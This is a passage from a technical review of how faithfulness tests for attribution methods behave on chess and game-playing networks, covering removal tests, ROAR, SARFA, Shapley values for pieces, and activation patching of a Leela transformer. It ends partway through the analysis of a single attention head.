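On the check mask, which does not depend on removing pieces, ablation and occlusion had the highest distances of the six methods with reported values. This comparison has its own bias, because the mask includes empty squares, which ablation cannot highlight.

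The same circularity affects scores that use no mask. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) objects that removal tests mostly measure how closely an attribution method resembles the test, which is itself treated as the truth. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), reports that a deliberately wrong attribution called Fake-CAM can score better than leading methods on existing tests. However, resembling the test does not guarantee the best score. In the original image tests by Petsiuk and colleagues, ranking patches by their individual drops came last of four methods.

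### Networks with weights set by hand

The masks in *Check Mate* are correct about chess, but a trained network can get the right answer in a different way. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) showed this in *AttributionLab* with two training images, each containing one shape in the center and another near the edge. Their network learned to classify both images perfectly, and still did so with only the shapes near the edge, but it did no better than chance with only the central shapes. An attribution that highlighted both shapes would have matched the design of the data but not what the network used.

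Zhang and colleagues therefore designed the network as well, setting its weights themselves. In their main task, each image has four patches of different colors on a dark gray background, and the network has to name the color with the most pixels. For each target color, it computes at every pixel

C = max(0, r + g + b − 2)

where r, g and b are 1 if the pixel's red, green and blue values match the target and 0 if they don't. C is 1 only if all three match. Later layers add up the matches. The correct attribution follows from this design. It is 1 for each pixel of the winning color, −1 for each pixel of the competing colors and 0 for the background.

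Trained networks can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. Zhang and colleagues imitate this "unseen data effect" with extra channels, randomly connected to the counting layers, that turn on for any color other than those of the targets and the background. Their deletion and insertion tests replace pixels with black, which looks almost the same as the background (red, green and blue values of 0 instead of 20) but turns the extra channels on. The output can then change even if the replaced pixel had no effect on the count.

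They ranked eight attribution methods by their agreement with the correct attribution, then checked how well three removal tests (insertion, deletion and sensitivity-N) reproduced the ranking. Sensitivity-N removes N pixels at random many times and measures how well the changes in output correlate with the total attributions of the removed pixels. In the table, 1 means a test put the methods in the correct order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the correct one. The last two rows are recalculated from the ranks in the paper's appendix.

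| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the effect, as reported | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Without the effect, as reported | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| With the effect, from printed ranks | −0.36 | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Without the effect, from printed ranks | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

On either calculation, the tests do worse with the effect than without it, but the reported figures don't match the paper's own ranks. The two conditions also differ in which pixels are judged, because Zhang and colleagues use only the pixels that support the winning color when the effect is present, but add those that count against it when the effect is absent. Deletion puts the eight methods in the same order both times, so the whole improvement in its correlation comes from the changed reference ranking. Insertion's order changes mainly because one method, DeepSHAP, which approximates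 Shapley values, moves from last place to first. The appendix also describes the second network inconsistently, as free of the effect in a heading but still subject to it in the text.

The experiment therefore shows how unfamiliar inputs can mislead a removal test, but does not reliably estimate how much. Such inputs can also mislead the attribution methods. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed the paper's faithfulness test when their baseline was black, but passed when it was the true background color.

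Another of their networks counts white pixels and returns the remainder after division by 30. Every white pixel contributes to the output, but removing 30 of them leaves it unchanged, so comparing the output with its original value can hide their contribution. Zhang and colleagues instead compared each step with the one before it and counted every change as a success. The resulting rankings correlated with the correct ones at 0.94 for insertion and 0.98 for deletion. However, the number of successes equals the number of white pixels removed, so the correct answer is practically built into this version of the test.

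The back-rank mate has a similar problem. White is still winning after the h7 pawn and the queen are both removed, so comparing the final position with the original would suggest that neither piece mattered. Comparing consecutive steps would show the winner changing twice if the pawn were removed first, but not at all if the queen were.

### When a board is unfamiliar

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with a constant color, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for classification was still there, but the original network could not use it in such unfamiliar images. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that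 existing removal tests often fail to separate valid attributions from random ones.

Chess networks are trained on boards with many empty squares, but removing several pieces at once may produce a board unlike those in the training data. For example, games almost never reach the position left by removing both queens and all the rooks from an opening position while keeping the pawns in place. Strong players also seldom play on for long after losing a queen for nothing, so the training data may include few positions with that imbalance. Some altered boards are illegal. If it is White's turn and only a black pawn stands between White's rook and Black's king, removing the pawn leaves Black in check on White's turn, which the rules do not allow.

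In photographs, unfamiliar images affect insertion more than deletion. Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from steps with highly unfamiliar images, while 80% of the deletion score came from steps with familiar ones. They also found that networks often confidently predicted a class for an image containing only the baseline. Chess may differ, because complete games used for training include many endgames with few pieces, though few of these have both kings still on their opening squares.

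Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, provide some direct evidence about unfamiliar chess boards. They trained a 270-million-parameter network to choose moves, using data that excluded all positions with extra pieces from promotion, such as a third queen. On boards with such extra pieces, 97.2% of the network's moves were legal, compared with 100% on ordinary boards. The share of its moves that were among Stockfish's top three fell from 79.5% to 39.5%. On more extreme boards, with up to 15 knights, that share was 3.7%.

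Knowing the rules therefore does not ensure good judgment on an unfamiliar board. But the network did nearly as well on puzzles with unfamiliar material as on ordinary ones, agreeing with Stockfish's top three in 84.8% of cases, compared with 87.2% on ordinary puzzles. Part of the larger drop may occur because boards with extra queens often have many winning moves, which makes it harder to match Stockfish's choice. The experiment also adds pieces, whereas a deletion test removes them, and it measures the network's choice of move, which may change differently from its value estimate.

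### Weighting by familiarity

One proposed repair gives unfamiliar inputs less weight. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, trained a separate network to estimate how closely an altered image resembles the original data. Their inlier score, s, is 1 for the original image and 0 for a completely gray one. They multiply the predicted probability, p, by s at every step of the deletion test:

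adjusted deletion score = area under the curve of p · s

They also multiply by the inlier score s in the attribution method from *RISE*, to make it more robust to unfamiliar images. On one set of photographs, the original method did better on the ordinary deletion score, where lower is better (0.187 against 0.212), but the modified method did better on the adjusted score (0.083 against 0.120). The modified method and the adjusted test both use s, so the method's advantage on that test may again come partly from this overlap.

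The formula itself is also flawed, because a low deletion score counts as good and s falls as the image becomes less familiar. If the predicted probability stayed at 0.80 throughout, a ranking that made the image unfamiliar quickly would still score better than one that did so slowly.

Multiplying the winning chance by zero would score every impossible board as a certain loss. It would be better to leave impossible boards out of the comparison, or to compare rankings only at steps where their boards are about equally familiar. The researcher would then have to report how many boards this excluded, because it might exclude more in some positions than in others.

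### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed a more thorough fix, called ROAR (remove and retrain). They remove the pixels an attribution ranks highest from every training and test image, then train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the highest-ranked pixels were informative. In their experiments, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings. Two methods that combine many noisy gradient estimates did much better.

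"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" first checks ROAR on artificial data with a known answer, in which only four of 16 features carry information about the label. The worst possible ranking puts those four last. When features were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as though the ranking were good. With retraining, as in ROAR, accuracy did not fall until the informative features were being removed, after 75% of the features had gone.

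This result supports ROAR as a test of which features carry information, but gives weaker support for it as a test of faithfulness. All 16 features shared a source of noise, and the original linear model could use the 12 uninformative ones to cancel that noise in the other four. Removing them would then take away something the model used, so the rapid fall without retraining may have been a correct result for that model.

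The underlying objection is that a retrained network is a different network. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that when accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original network as well. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as closer to a test of whether a method identifies a dataset's key features. When accuracy does not fall, the removed features may still have been important to the original network, because the new one can learn to use substitutes.

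ROAR scores can also improve when an attribution becomes less informative. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred attributions without consulting the network, which cannot add information about how it works. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. They explain this by ROAR's bias toward removing solid blocks of pixels. On bird photographs, removing a random half of the pixels left a retrained network with 71.0% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left it with 28.2%. Pieces on neighboring squares don't duplicate each other as neighboring pixels do, so this bias may be weaker in chess.

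A retrained value network could use other cues in place of the ones removed. Suppose the attribution correctly ranks Black's h7 pawn first in many positions with a back-rank mate. ROAR would remove the pawn from all of them but keep the original result, a win for White. The new network could then learn that a rook on an open file, a king on g8 and a gap on h7 usually mean that White wins. Its predictions would stay accurate, so the pawn would wrongly appear unimportant.

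## Tests on game-playing systems and the positions they used

Researchers have rarely relied on quiet positions to test explanations of game-playing systems. The best-known chess test uses puzzles, nearly all of them tactical, and the most closely related study of a value head uses self-play positions without sorting them by type. One chess study uses only quiet positions, but it tests verbal descriptions of good moves rather than attributions. The larger gap is that, on tactical positions, researchers have mostly explained a chosen move or the result of a search, and seldom the value that a network gives in a single pass.

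### Puzzles with one correct move

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) introduced SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), which scores each piece by its importance to a particular move. Its chess tests used Stockfish 10, which combined a heuristic evaluation with a search, so the scores being explained already reflected later moves.

"Explain Your Move" opens with a position in which White traps Black's queen and rook by playing a bishop to b6, where a knight on a4 protects it. White's queen on d1 has nothing to do with the tactic, but removing it makes every White move worse, so two earlier methods mark it as important. Greydanus and colleagues measure how much the position's value, or the whole set of move probabilities, changes when part of the input changes. Iyer and colleagues measure the change in the value of the chosen move.

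SARFA compares the chosen move with the alternatives instead. Let Q(s, a) be the value of move a in position s, let m be the chosen move, and let s′ be the position after removing a piece. Then

P(s, m) = exp Q(s, m) / Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over all legal moves a

Δp = P(s, m) − P(s′, m)

A piece has a high Δp if removing it hurts the chosen move more than the others. Another term, K = 1/(1 + D), lowers the score if the removal also reshuffles the other moves among themselves. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero if the other moves keep their relative values. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two terms:

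SARFA score = 2 · K · Δp / (K + Δp)

In an invented example of how this differs from explaining a value, White has three legal moves worth 2, 0 and 0, and the position has the value of its best move, which is 2.

| Piece removed | Move values afterwards | Δp | K | SARFA score | Change in the position's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White's queen | 1, −1, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| White's knight | 0, 0, 0 | 0.454 | 1 | 0.624 | −2 |
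| Black's pawn | 2, 2, 0 | 0.319 | 0.753 | 0.448 | 0 |

SARFA gives the queen no credit, although half of the position's value depends on it. It gives the pawn a fairly high score because removing the pawn makes another move just as good, even though White's prospects stay the same. These scores are reasonable as explanations of the move but wrong as explanations of the position's value. They also depend on the unit, because the exponential function exaggerates differences expressed in centipawns far more than the same differences expressed in pawns.

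Puri and colleagues ran two tests on chess puzzles. In one, they collected 100 puzzles with a single correct move and asked three experts rated above 2200, roughly master level, to mark the pieces that mattered for that move. They then compared the majority view with the attributions. SARFA's area under the ROC curve was 0.92, which means a marked piece had a 92% chance of scoring higher than an unmarked one. The area was still 0.92 after they removed a random unmarked piece from each puzzle.

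For the other test, they gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, with or without an attribution map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

Puri and colleagues report that players solved fewer than half as many puzzles with the maps by Iyer and colleagues as with no maps, yet they describe those maps as marginally better than none.

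These results show that SARFA gives good hints, but a map that marks the queen may be faithful to the value of the position and still mislead a solver. Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, make a similar objection to the experts' markings, which measure whether a map agrees with human reasoning rather than whether it reflects the agent's. Stockfish's reasoning probably overlaps a good deal with the experts', because a search that finds the only winning move has to find roughly the line they had in mind. A network that evaluates the position in one pass may not represent that line at all.

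Removing one piece at a time can still work in tactical positions. In another example from Puri and colleagues, White sacrifices the queen on h7, Black's king has to take it, and a rook mates on h5 because a bishop guards g6. SARFA highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop, since removing any one of them ruins the move. If two bishops guarded g6, SARFA would have trouble, as would any test that removes one piece at a time, because removing just one bishop would leave the mate intact. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that scoring each piece separately ignores such dependencies, and that removal can't show the importance of an empty square.

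*Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations*, like *Explain Your Move*, explains moves and relies on puzzles. It adapts LIME, a method that alters an input many times and fits a simple model, often a weighted sum, to the resulting outputs. The adapted version moves pieces to other squares as well as removing them, which lets it score the king. On 102 chess puzzles, it did about as well as the best existing methods.

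### The value of a state and the value of an action

Huber and colleagues studied the difference between explaining a value and explaining a choice in video games. Their agents played Pac-Man, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Breakout using networks that estimate the reward the agent can expect from each action. Each estimate reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is compared with the others. Suppose two actions are worth 10.0 and 9.8, but would be worth 6.0 and 5.8 without some object on the screen. The object raises both values by 4.0, so it greatly affects the value of the situation without changing which action the agent prefers.

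One study compared five attribution methods: occlusion, LIME, SARFA, the random masks from *RISE*, and the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues. One of its tests replaces a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. An attribution that reflects what the network learned should then change. The blurring method's attributions barely changed when the output layer was randomised, because the method measured general changes across all the outputs. It improved when it was modified to measure changes in the output for a specific action.

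Huber and colleagues also used a version of the insertion test, scoring separately how well each map captured the value of the action and the value of the state. The methods performed quite differently on the two, and they conclude that the best method for explaining a choice may be the wrong one for explaining a value. With an AlphaZero-style network, a researcher can avoid mixing the two by recording only the value head's output. But a method that did well on SARFA's puzzles has not been shown to have an advantage in explaining that output.

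The quiet and tactical labels from chess don't fit Atari games neatly. Huber and colleagues describe a related difficulty in which an agent's decision may depend on later rewards that can't be seen in the current state.

### Self-play positions in Breakthrough

The closest thing to a faithfulness test for a game-playing value head used Breakthrough, a board game with simpler rules than chess. Each piece moves one square forward, straight or diagonally, and captures only diagonally. The first player to get a piece to the far side wins, and there are no draws. For *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (2022), Pálsson and Björnsson trained an AlphaZero-style network on 630,000 games it played against itself, using a board with five columns and six rows. They explained only the network's value head.

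The study compared seven attribution methods on the same network: occlusion, LIME, two gradient methods, Shapley value sampling, GradientShap and DeepLIFT. Shapley value sampling adds pieces to an empty board in random orders and averages the change each piece causes in the network's output. GradientShap averages gradients over several baselines. DeepLIFT passes the difference between the actual output and the baseline output back through the network.

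To get test positions, Pálsson and Björnsson stopped 10,000 self-play games, each at a random point 10 to 30 moves in. They removed the piece a method ranked highest for the player to move, let the agent finish the game, and recorded how often that player won. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) also gives each method's results for removing the piece it ranked lowest. The table shows the share of games won from positions the network rated as level (average value 0.00) and nearly won (average 0.90).

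| Method | Level, highest piece removed | Level, lowest piece removed | Nearly won, highest piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| GradientShap | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

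Occlusion was the best method for finding the most damaging piece to remove. It was less good at finding a harmless one, since removing its lowest-ranked piece made the player win somewhat less often. Removing the piece that Shapley value sampling ranked lowest raised the win rate in level positions from 0.51 to 0.58. Pálsson suggests that the removal may have saved the player from zugzwang, in which having to move is a disadvantage. The win rate would also rise if the method ranked harmful pieces last.

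Pálsson and Björnsson took positions in which the player to move had a slight advantage and removed that player's pieces one by one, starting with those each method ranked least important. A good ranking keeps the win rate high for longer. LIME and Shapley value sampling did best, while occlusion and gradient times input did worst. The either-or rule predicts occlusion's poor result, since occlusion ranks two interchangeable pieces near the bottom and the test soon removes both.

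The last of these tests is the closest to a test of tactics, and it removes nothing from the position. Pálsson and Björnsson measured how much importance each method gave to the piece that eventually won the game by reaching the far side, four moves before it did so. LIME and Shapley value sampling gave that piece high importance, and occlusion gave it the least of all the methods. But the test doesn't measure faithfulness alone, because a network could correctly evaluate a position as won without identifying which piece will get through. When two attackers threaten to break through, the defender's reply may decide which one does, and an attribution that correctly divided the credit between them would score lower.

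One position from the study shows why the methods differ. White's pieces on d4 and c3 can together force a win. LIME and Shapley value sampling also give a lot of importance to Black's defender on b4, because White would have more ways to win without it. Occlusion gives the defender much less importance, presumably because White is already winning and another way to win hardly changes the value. The defender matters mainly on boards where White's attack from d4 and c3 is missing.

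The removal tests don't isolate the value head, because Pálsson and Björnsson judge each ranking by the result of games played after the removal, and those games also depend on the agent's search and policy. A piece can therefore count as important because losing it changes the play, even if the value head ignored it. A deletion score would measure the value head's output on the altered board directly.

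Pálsson and Björnsson grouped the positions by the network's value, not by whether a capture or a forced win was near. They stopped games at random points, which on such a small board probably produced many quiet and many tactical positions. They also trained a second model to predict each piece's importance from simple facts about it. For Shapley value sampling, the piece's row was by far the strongest predictor, and the number of captures open to the piece hardly mattered. On average, the attributions mainly reflected how far a piece had advanced. However, an average over unsorted positions can hide a failure on the minority where captures decide the game.

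### Limiting what the network can see

Hammersborg and Strümke tried to avoid the trouble with altered boards by building the alteration into the training. In Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, they argue that removing even one piece usually changes the nature of a chess position, so nearby boards are a poor guide to it. They add a masking network in front of the playing network. For each kind of piece on each square, the masking network gives a probability P of letting the information through, and a random draw X between 0 and 1 settles it:

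mask = 1 if P > X, otherwise 0

Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises the sum of all the probabilities, so the masking network learns to pass on as little as it can while keeping predictions accurate. The probabilities are the attribution, which Hammersborg and Strümke call an information-importance map. Unlike a piece-removal test, the map can assign importance to an empty square, because passing that square on shows that it is empty.

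The paper claims a strong guarantee that the playing network can't use anything the mask has blocked. But this network is a copy trained to reproduce the original's move probabilities, because training from scratch behind a mask would take millions of games. The map therefore explains the copy rather than the original network, and it covers only the policy, not the value.

The other problem is especially serious for tactics. The masking network receives the whole board, so its choice of what to pass on can carry information. In the back-rank position, it could find the mate itself and pass on only White's rook. The copy could then learn to play the rook to e8 whenever it receives a board with a lone rook on e1. The map would mark only the rook as important, although the decision also depended on Black's three pawns. The guarantee covers the playing network but not what the masking network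 computes.

The input format also matters for ordinary removal tests. Some Leela networks take the seven preceding positions along with the current one. If a researcher removes a rook from the current board but leaves it in the history, the network receives a sequence in which the rook has just vanished. Pálsson and Björnsson avoided this by training their Breakthrough network on the current position alone.

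### Shapley values for chess pieces

Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, divides a chess engine's evaluation among the individual pieces. He first converts Stockfish's centipawn score c into a winning chance for White:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 · c))

A lead of 100 centipawns becomes 0.59 and a lead of 900 becomes 0.965, which keeps the huge numbers that engines use for forced mates from swamping everything else. The features are the n pieces other than the kings. With f(S) as the evaluation when only the kings and the pieces in S are on the board, piece i gets

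φᵢ = Σ [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other pieces, and |S| is the number of pieces in S. This is the same as adding the pieces to the board in every possible order and averaging the change when piece i arrives. The contributions start from 0.5, the value of a board with two kings, and add up to the value of the full position.

The number of boards doubles with each extra piece and exceeds a billion when all 30 removable pieces are present. Spinnato evaluates at most 10,000 boards per position and gives about 14 pieces as the practical limit, which takes around five minutes on a laptop.

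Spinnato illustrates the method with eight positions, which include both positional play and tactics. In one, a trapped black rook on b5 contributes 0.32 to Black's side, while a freer white rook on b2 contributes 0.56 to White's. In another, the queen that Black can't move because of a pin ranks as the worst piece. Other examples show a bad bishop, a knight that plays little part in a mating puzzle, and a position where Stockfish and Leela disagree about the value of a rook. The attributions mostly match what a chess teacher would say. Spinnato does not compute a deletion score, an insertion score or any other measure of faithfulness, and he recommends treating the contributions as teaching aids.

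### Credit for tactics that are not on the board

In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour. Black is winning easily, and the pawn gets in the way of White's own pieces. Spinnato explains that without the pawn, White would have a mate on several of the altered boards.

The credit can come entirely from such boards. In an invented example, White has an attacker and a pawn that blocks it, and Black has a defender. Black wins (0) whenever the defender is present. White mates (1) if the attacker is present without the defender or the pawn. Every other combination is level (0.5). Black is winning in the full position, and removing White's pawn changes nothing because the defender is still there. Yet the pawn's Shapley value is −0.083. All of it comes from the order in which the attacker is added first, the pawn second and the defender last. In that order, the pawn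 lowers the value from 1 to 0.5 by blocking a mate that the defender would have prevented anyway.

| Piece | Change when it arrives last, completing the real position | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| White's attacker | 0 | +0.167 |
| White's blocking pawn | 0 | −0.083 |
| Black's defender | −0.5 | −0.583 |

The three values add up to −0.5, the difference between the real position and two bare kings. Because Shapley values average over altered boards, they measure more than what the real position depends on. In a position with 14 removable pieces, the effect of removing a piece from the real board makes up only one-fourteenth of the weight in its Shapley value. The rest comes from boards with at least one other piece missing. Spinnato warns that a piece's contribution isn't the change that its removal would cause. He doesn't give the evaluation after removing only the f4 pawn, so we can't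 tell how much of its contribution comes from the real position.

This problem is smaller in quiet positions. If each piece adds about the same amount to the network's evaluation on every board, its average effect across boards is close to its effect on the real board. In tactical positions, removing a defender or a blocker can create a mate or a fork that was never in the actual game, and the Shapley value mixes the effects of these artificial tactics with those of the real ones.

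The same examples also involve a search, with Stockfish 17.1 given five seconds for the original position and 0.1 seconds for each altered board. Even 0.1 seconds is enough to find many short mates. When the f4 pawn is credited with stopping a mate, the search may have found that mate by playing out the moves, so the example can't show that Stockfish's network can detect it.

The two time limits also cause a problem in tactical positions. Suppose a five-second search finds a winning combination that a 0.1-second search misses. The original position then gets a higher value than it would from the 0.1-second search used on the altered boards. If the contributions still have to add up to the five-second value, some pieces must get credit for the extra search time. In a quiet position the two searches give nearly the same value, so this effect is small.

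### Repairing illegal boards

When removing pieces makes a position illegal, Spinnato first gives the move to the other side. If the position is still illegal, he scores it 0.5.

For example, if the removed piece was shielding Black's king from check on White's turn, the method gives Black the move, so the piece's measured effect also includes the value of a turn. In the back-rank position, giving Black the move was enough to turn a win for White into a loss.

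If both kings are in check, the board is illegal whoever is to move, so it gets the fallback value of 0.5, which means a draw, even if one side is a queen ahead. Open lines towards both kings produce such boards, and open lines are common in tactical positions, so the repairs probably distort attributions for tactical positions more than for quiet ones. Spinnato doesn't report how many boards needed either repair.

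### Motifs tested on quiet endpoints

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) is the only study that deliberately selects quiet chess positions, and it explains moves in words. Press and Golubev ask language models why one move is better than another. Each answer must be a motif, a short program that takes a board position and returns true or false, such as "the player to move is ahead in material".

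Press and Golubev begin with 100 positions from master games in which exactly one move keeps an advantage of 75 to 125 centipawns. Stockfish 18 then plays on after that move and after a weaker one. From these continuations they keep 12 positions where the advantage survives and 12 that follow the weaker move. They add eight "nearby negatives", which share most of their moves with a good continuation but end with a mistake that loses the advantage. A motif should be true on the good positions and false on the others. They show the model four good and four bad positions, and test its motifs on eight unseen positions from each of the three groups. The score is the lowest of the three accuracies.

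Nearby negative examples reveal motifs that fit only by accident. In one position, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" separated the good examples from the bad ones, but it was equally true after the mistake.

BinProp builds a collection of motifs in advance. A language model proposes a motif, and a program measures how much more often it is true in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones. BinProp keeps the motif if the difference exceeds one percentage point and the motif doesn't overlap too much with a better one. After 100 proposals, BinProp explains a move by choosing the motifs that fit the example positions and separate winning from losing positions well.

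Averaged over eight language models, the score rose from 0.079 with direct prompting to 0.235 with BinProp. Fable 5 had the highest score, 0.296, up from 0.031. The gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was small enough that its confidence interval included zero. These scores are low. A program that answered at random on every board would average about 0.35, since each of its three accuracies would be near one-half. Most motifs do worse because they tend to give the same answer on all the boards from one game, which makes at least one of the accuracies very low.

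Other checks suggest that the motifs still contain useful chess knowledge. When Press and Golubev used sets of motifs to choose between continuations, higher-scoring sets matched Stockfish more often (a correlation of 0.66). Fifteen titled players preferred BinProp's explanations in 59.9% of 232 comparisons, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 48.5% to 70.9%. BinProp also raised the scores of all eight models in Go and shogi. In draughts it raised seven models' scores but lowered Fable 5's from 0.355 to 0.241.

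Press and Golubev filter for quietness so that they don't judge a motif in the middle of an exchange. They also exclude forced mates because they consider the mating line to be an explanation already. A chess position counts as quiet if neither king is in check, no pawn attacks a more valuable piece, and no attacked piece or pawn is undefended. Only the final positions of the continuations have to be quiet. The starting positions can be tactical, and some probably are, since only one move keeps the advantage. The draughts version requires that no capture is available, and the procedures for Go and shogi include no quietness filter.

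The chess filter checks only the current position, not the moves that could follow, so it can miss a tactic. The back-rank position passes because neither king is in check, Black's queen attacks only the f2 pawn, which White's king defends, and White's rook attacks nothing. Yet White has mate in one. The study's limits on the engine's evaluation would exclude this position, but smaller tactics could get through.

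None of this tests whether an explanation is faithful to a network. Press and Golubev say their score measures how well chess ideas carry over to new positions, not whether those ideas match the engine's internal reasoning. So the only chess study here that filters for quiet positions can't show that value attributions work on those positions, let alone that they fail on tactical ones.

### The positions used in each study

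Literature searches up to October 2026 found no experiment that measured the faithfulness of value attributions separately on quiet and tactical positions, though the searches weren't exhaustive and may have missed one. The Breakthrough study comes closest because it explains a value head on thousands of positions, which someone could still sort into the two groups. The table also includes the checkmate study by Mücke and Pfahler, whose network classified positions instead of estimating their value.

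| Study | What it explains | Positions | Type | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puri and colleagues | Move chosen by Stockfish 10 with search | 100 puzzles marked by experts, and 15 for solvers | Tactical | Agreement with experts; success at solving puzzles |
| *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* | Moves of a chess agent | 102 puzzles | Tactical | Comparison with existing methods |
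| Mücke and Pfahler | Classification as checkmate, check or neither | Human games ending in checkmate | Grouped by check and checkmate | Agreement with masks computed from the rules |
| *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* | Value head in Breakthrough | 10,000 self-play positions for the main test | Unsorted | Games played after removals; importance of the winning piece |
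| Huber and colleagues | Action and state values in Atari games | Frames from four games | Not applicable | Randomised layers; insertion |
| Hammersborg and Strümke | Policy of a retrained copy of a Leela network | Positions from complete games | Unsorted | Restriction of the copy's input by a mask |
| Spinnato | Stockfish 17.1 evaluation with search | Eight illustrative positions | Mixed | Inspection of examples |
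| Press and Golubev | Preference for one move over another | 100 chess positions with 32 continuations each | Quiet endpoints | Accuracy of motifs on unseen positions; players' preferences |

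## Experiments on look-ahead inside chess networks

Removing a piece shows how a network's output responds to a different board, but not how the network computes that output. Suppose two networks give the same output on every board, one by working through a line of play and the other by recognizing a pattern. Every deletion and insertion test would give identical results for both, because those tests use only inputs and outputs. A researcher has to change the computation inside the networks to tell them apart. Leela's transformer networks suit this kind of experiment because they keep separate information for each square from the first layer to the last.

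### Activation patching and component ablation

The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has a list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. At the input, a square's list mainly describes what stands on that square. Each of the 15 layers then updates every list, using attention heads to bring in information from other squares and a feed-forward step to process each list separately. After the last layer, the policy head scores each move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands (the target square).

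Activation patching measures how much an output depends on one of these lists. The researcher runs the network on the original position and on an altered one, which differs by a single piece, and saves the activations from both runs. The researcher then runs the original position again, but after one chosen layer replaces one square's list with the list from the altered run. The later layers continue as usual, and the researcher records the change in the output:

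patching effect = L(original) − L(patched), where L = ln[p / (1 − p)]

Here p is the probability that the policy head gives to the right move, and L is the log odds of that move. Patching each square at each layer separately takes 64 × 15 = 960 runs per position.

Patching can only reveal information that differs between the two boards. If a square's activations are the same in both runs, replacing them changes nothing, however much the network relies on them. Jenner and colleagues therefore picked board alterations that changed the network's choice of move but had little effect on a much weaker network.

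Component ablation switches off part of the network, usually by setting it to zero, while the board stays the same. The part can be as small as one attention entry, which controls how much information moves from one square to another. Each head has an entry for every ordered pair of squares, so there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries per head and about 1.5 million across the network's 360 heads.

Component ablation shares some weaknesses with piece removal. Later layers may rarely receive a zero from the ablated component during normal play, so they may respond oddly to it. And if two heads carry the same information, switching off either one changes little, just as removing one of two interchangeable pieces changes little under the either-or rule.

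### The square of the third move

In the mate described earlier, White plays a knight to g6, Black takes it, and White mates with a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues changed what stands on h6. Patching had its largest effect at h6 after an early layer, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6 in the late layers.

This progression starts at h6 because the two input boards differ only there, and it ends at g6 because the policy head computes the knight move's score partly from that square. But nothing in the network's design requires it to store anything important on h4, which matters only because of a move White has yet to play.

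The averages over about 22,500 puzzles show the same pattern. Patching the third move's target square after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. For comparison, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's target. These effects averaged only 0.55, even though choosing the largest of 61 makes the comparison demanding.

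The opponent's reply showed no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best defense doesn't make White's first move look worse.

The puzzles also contain unusually many sacrifices. In 83% of them, compared with 47% in the unfiltered collection, the reply lands on the same square as the first move because the opponent captures the piece that has just moved. The effects were generally much weaker in the other 17%, so the average of 1.88 represents sacrifices better than tactics in general.

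### One attention entry and the heads for each piece

Information on h4 has to reach g6 or the knight's starting square before the policy head can use it to score the knight move. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in its attention pattern was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's.

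They then set only that entry to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect. But in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square from the first move, zeroing the other entries had a larger effect than zeroing this one, so L12H12 may do something else in those puzzles.

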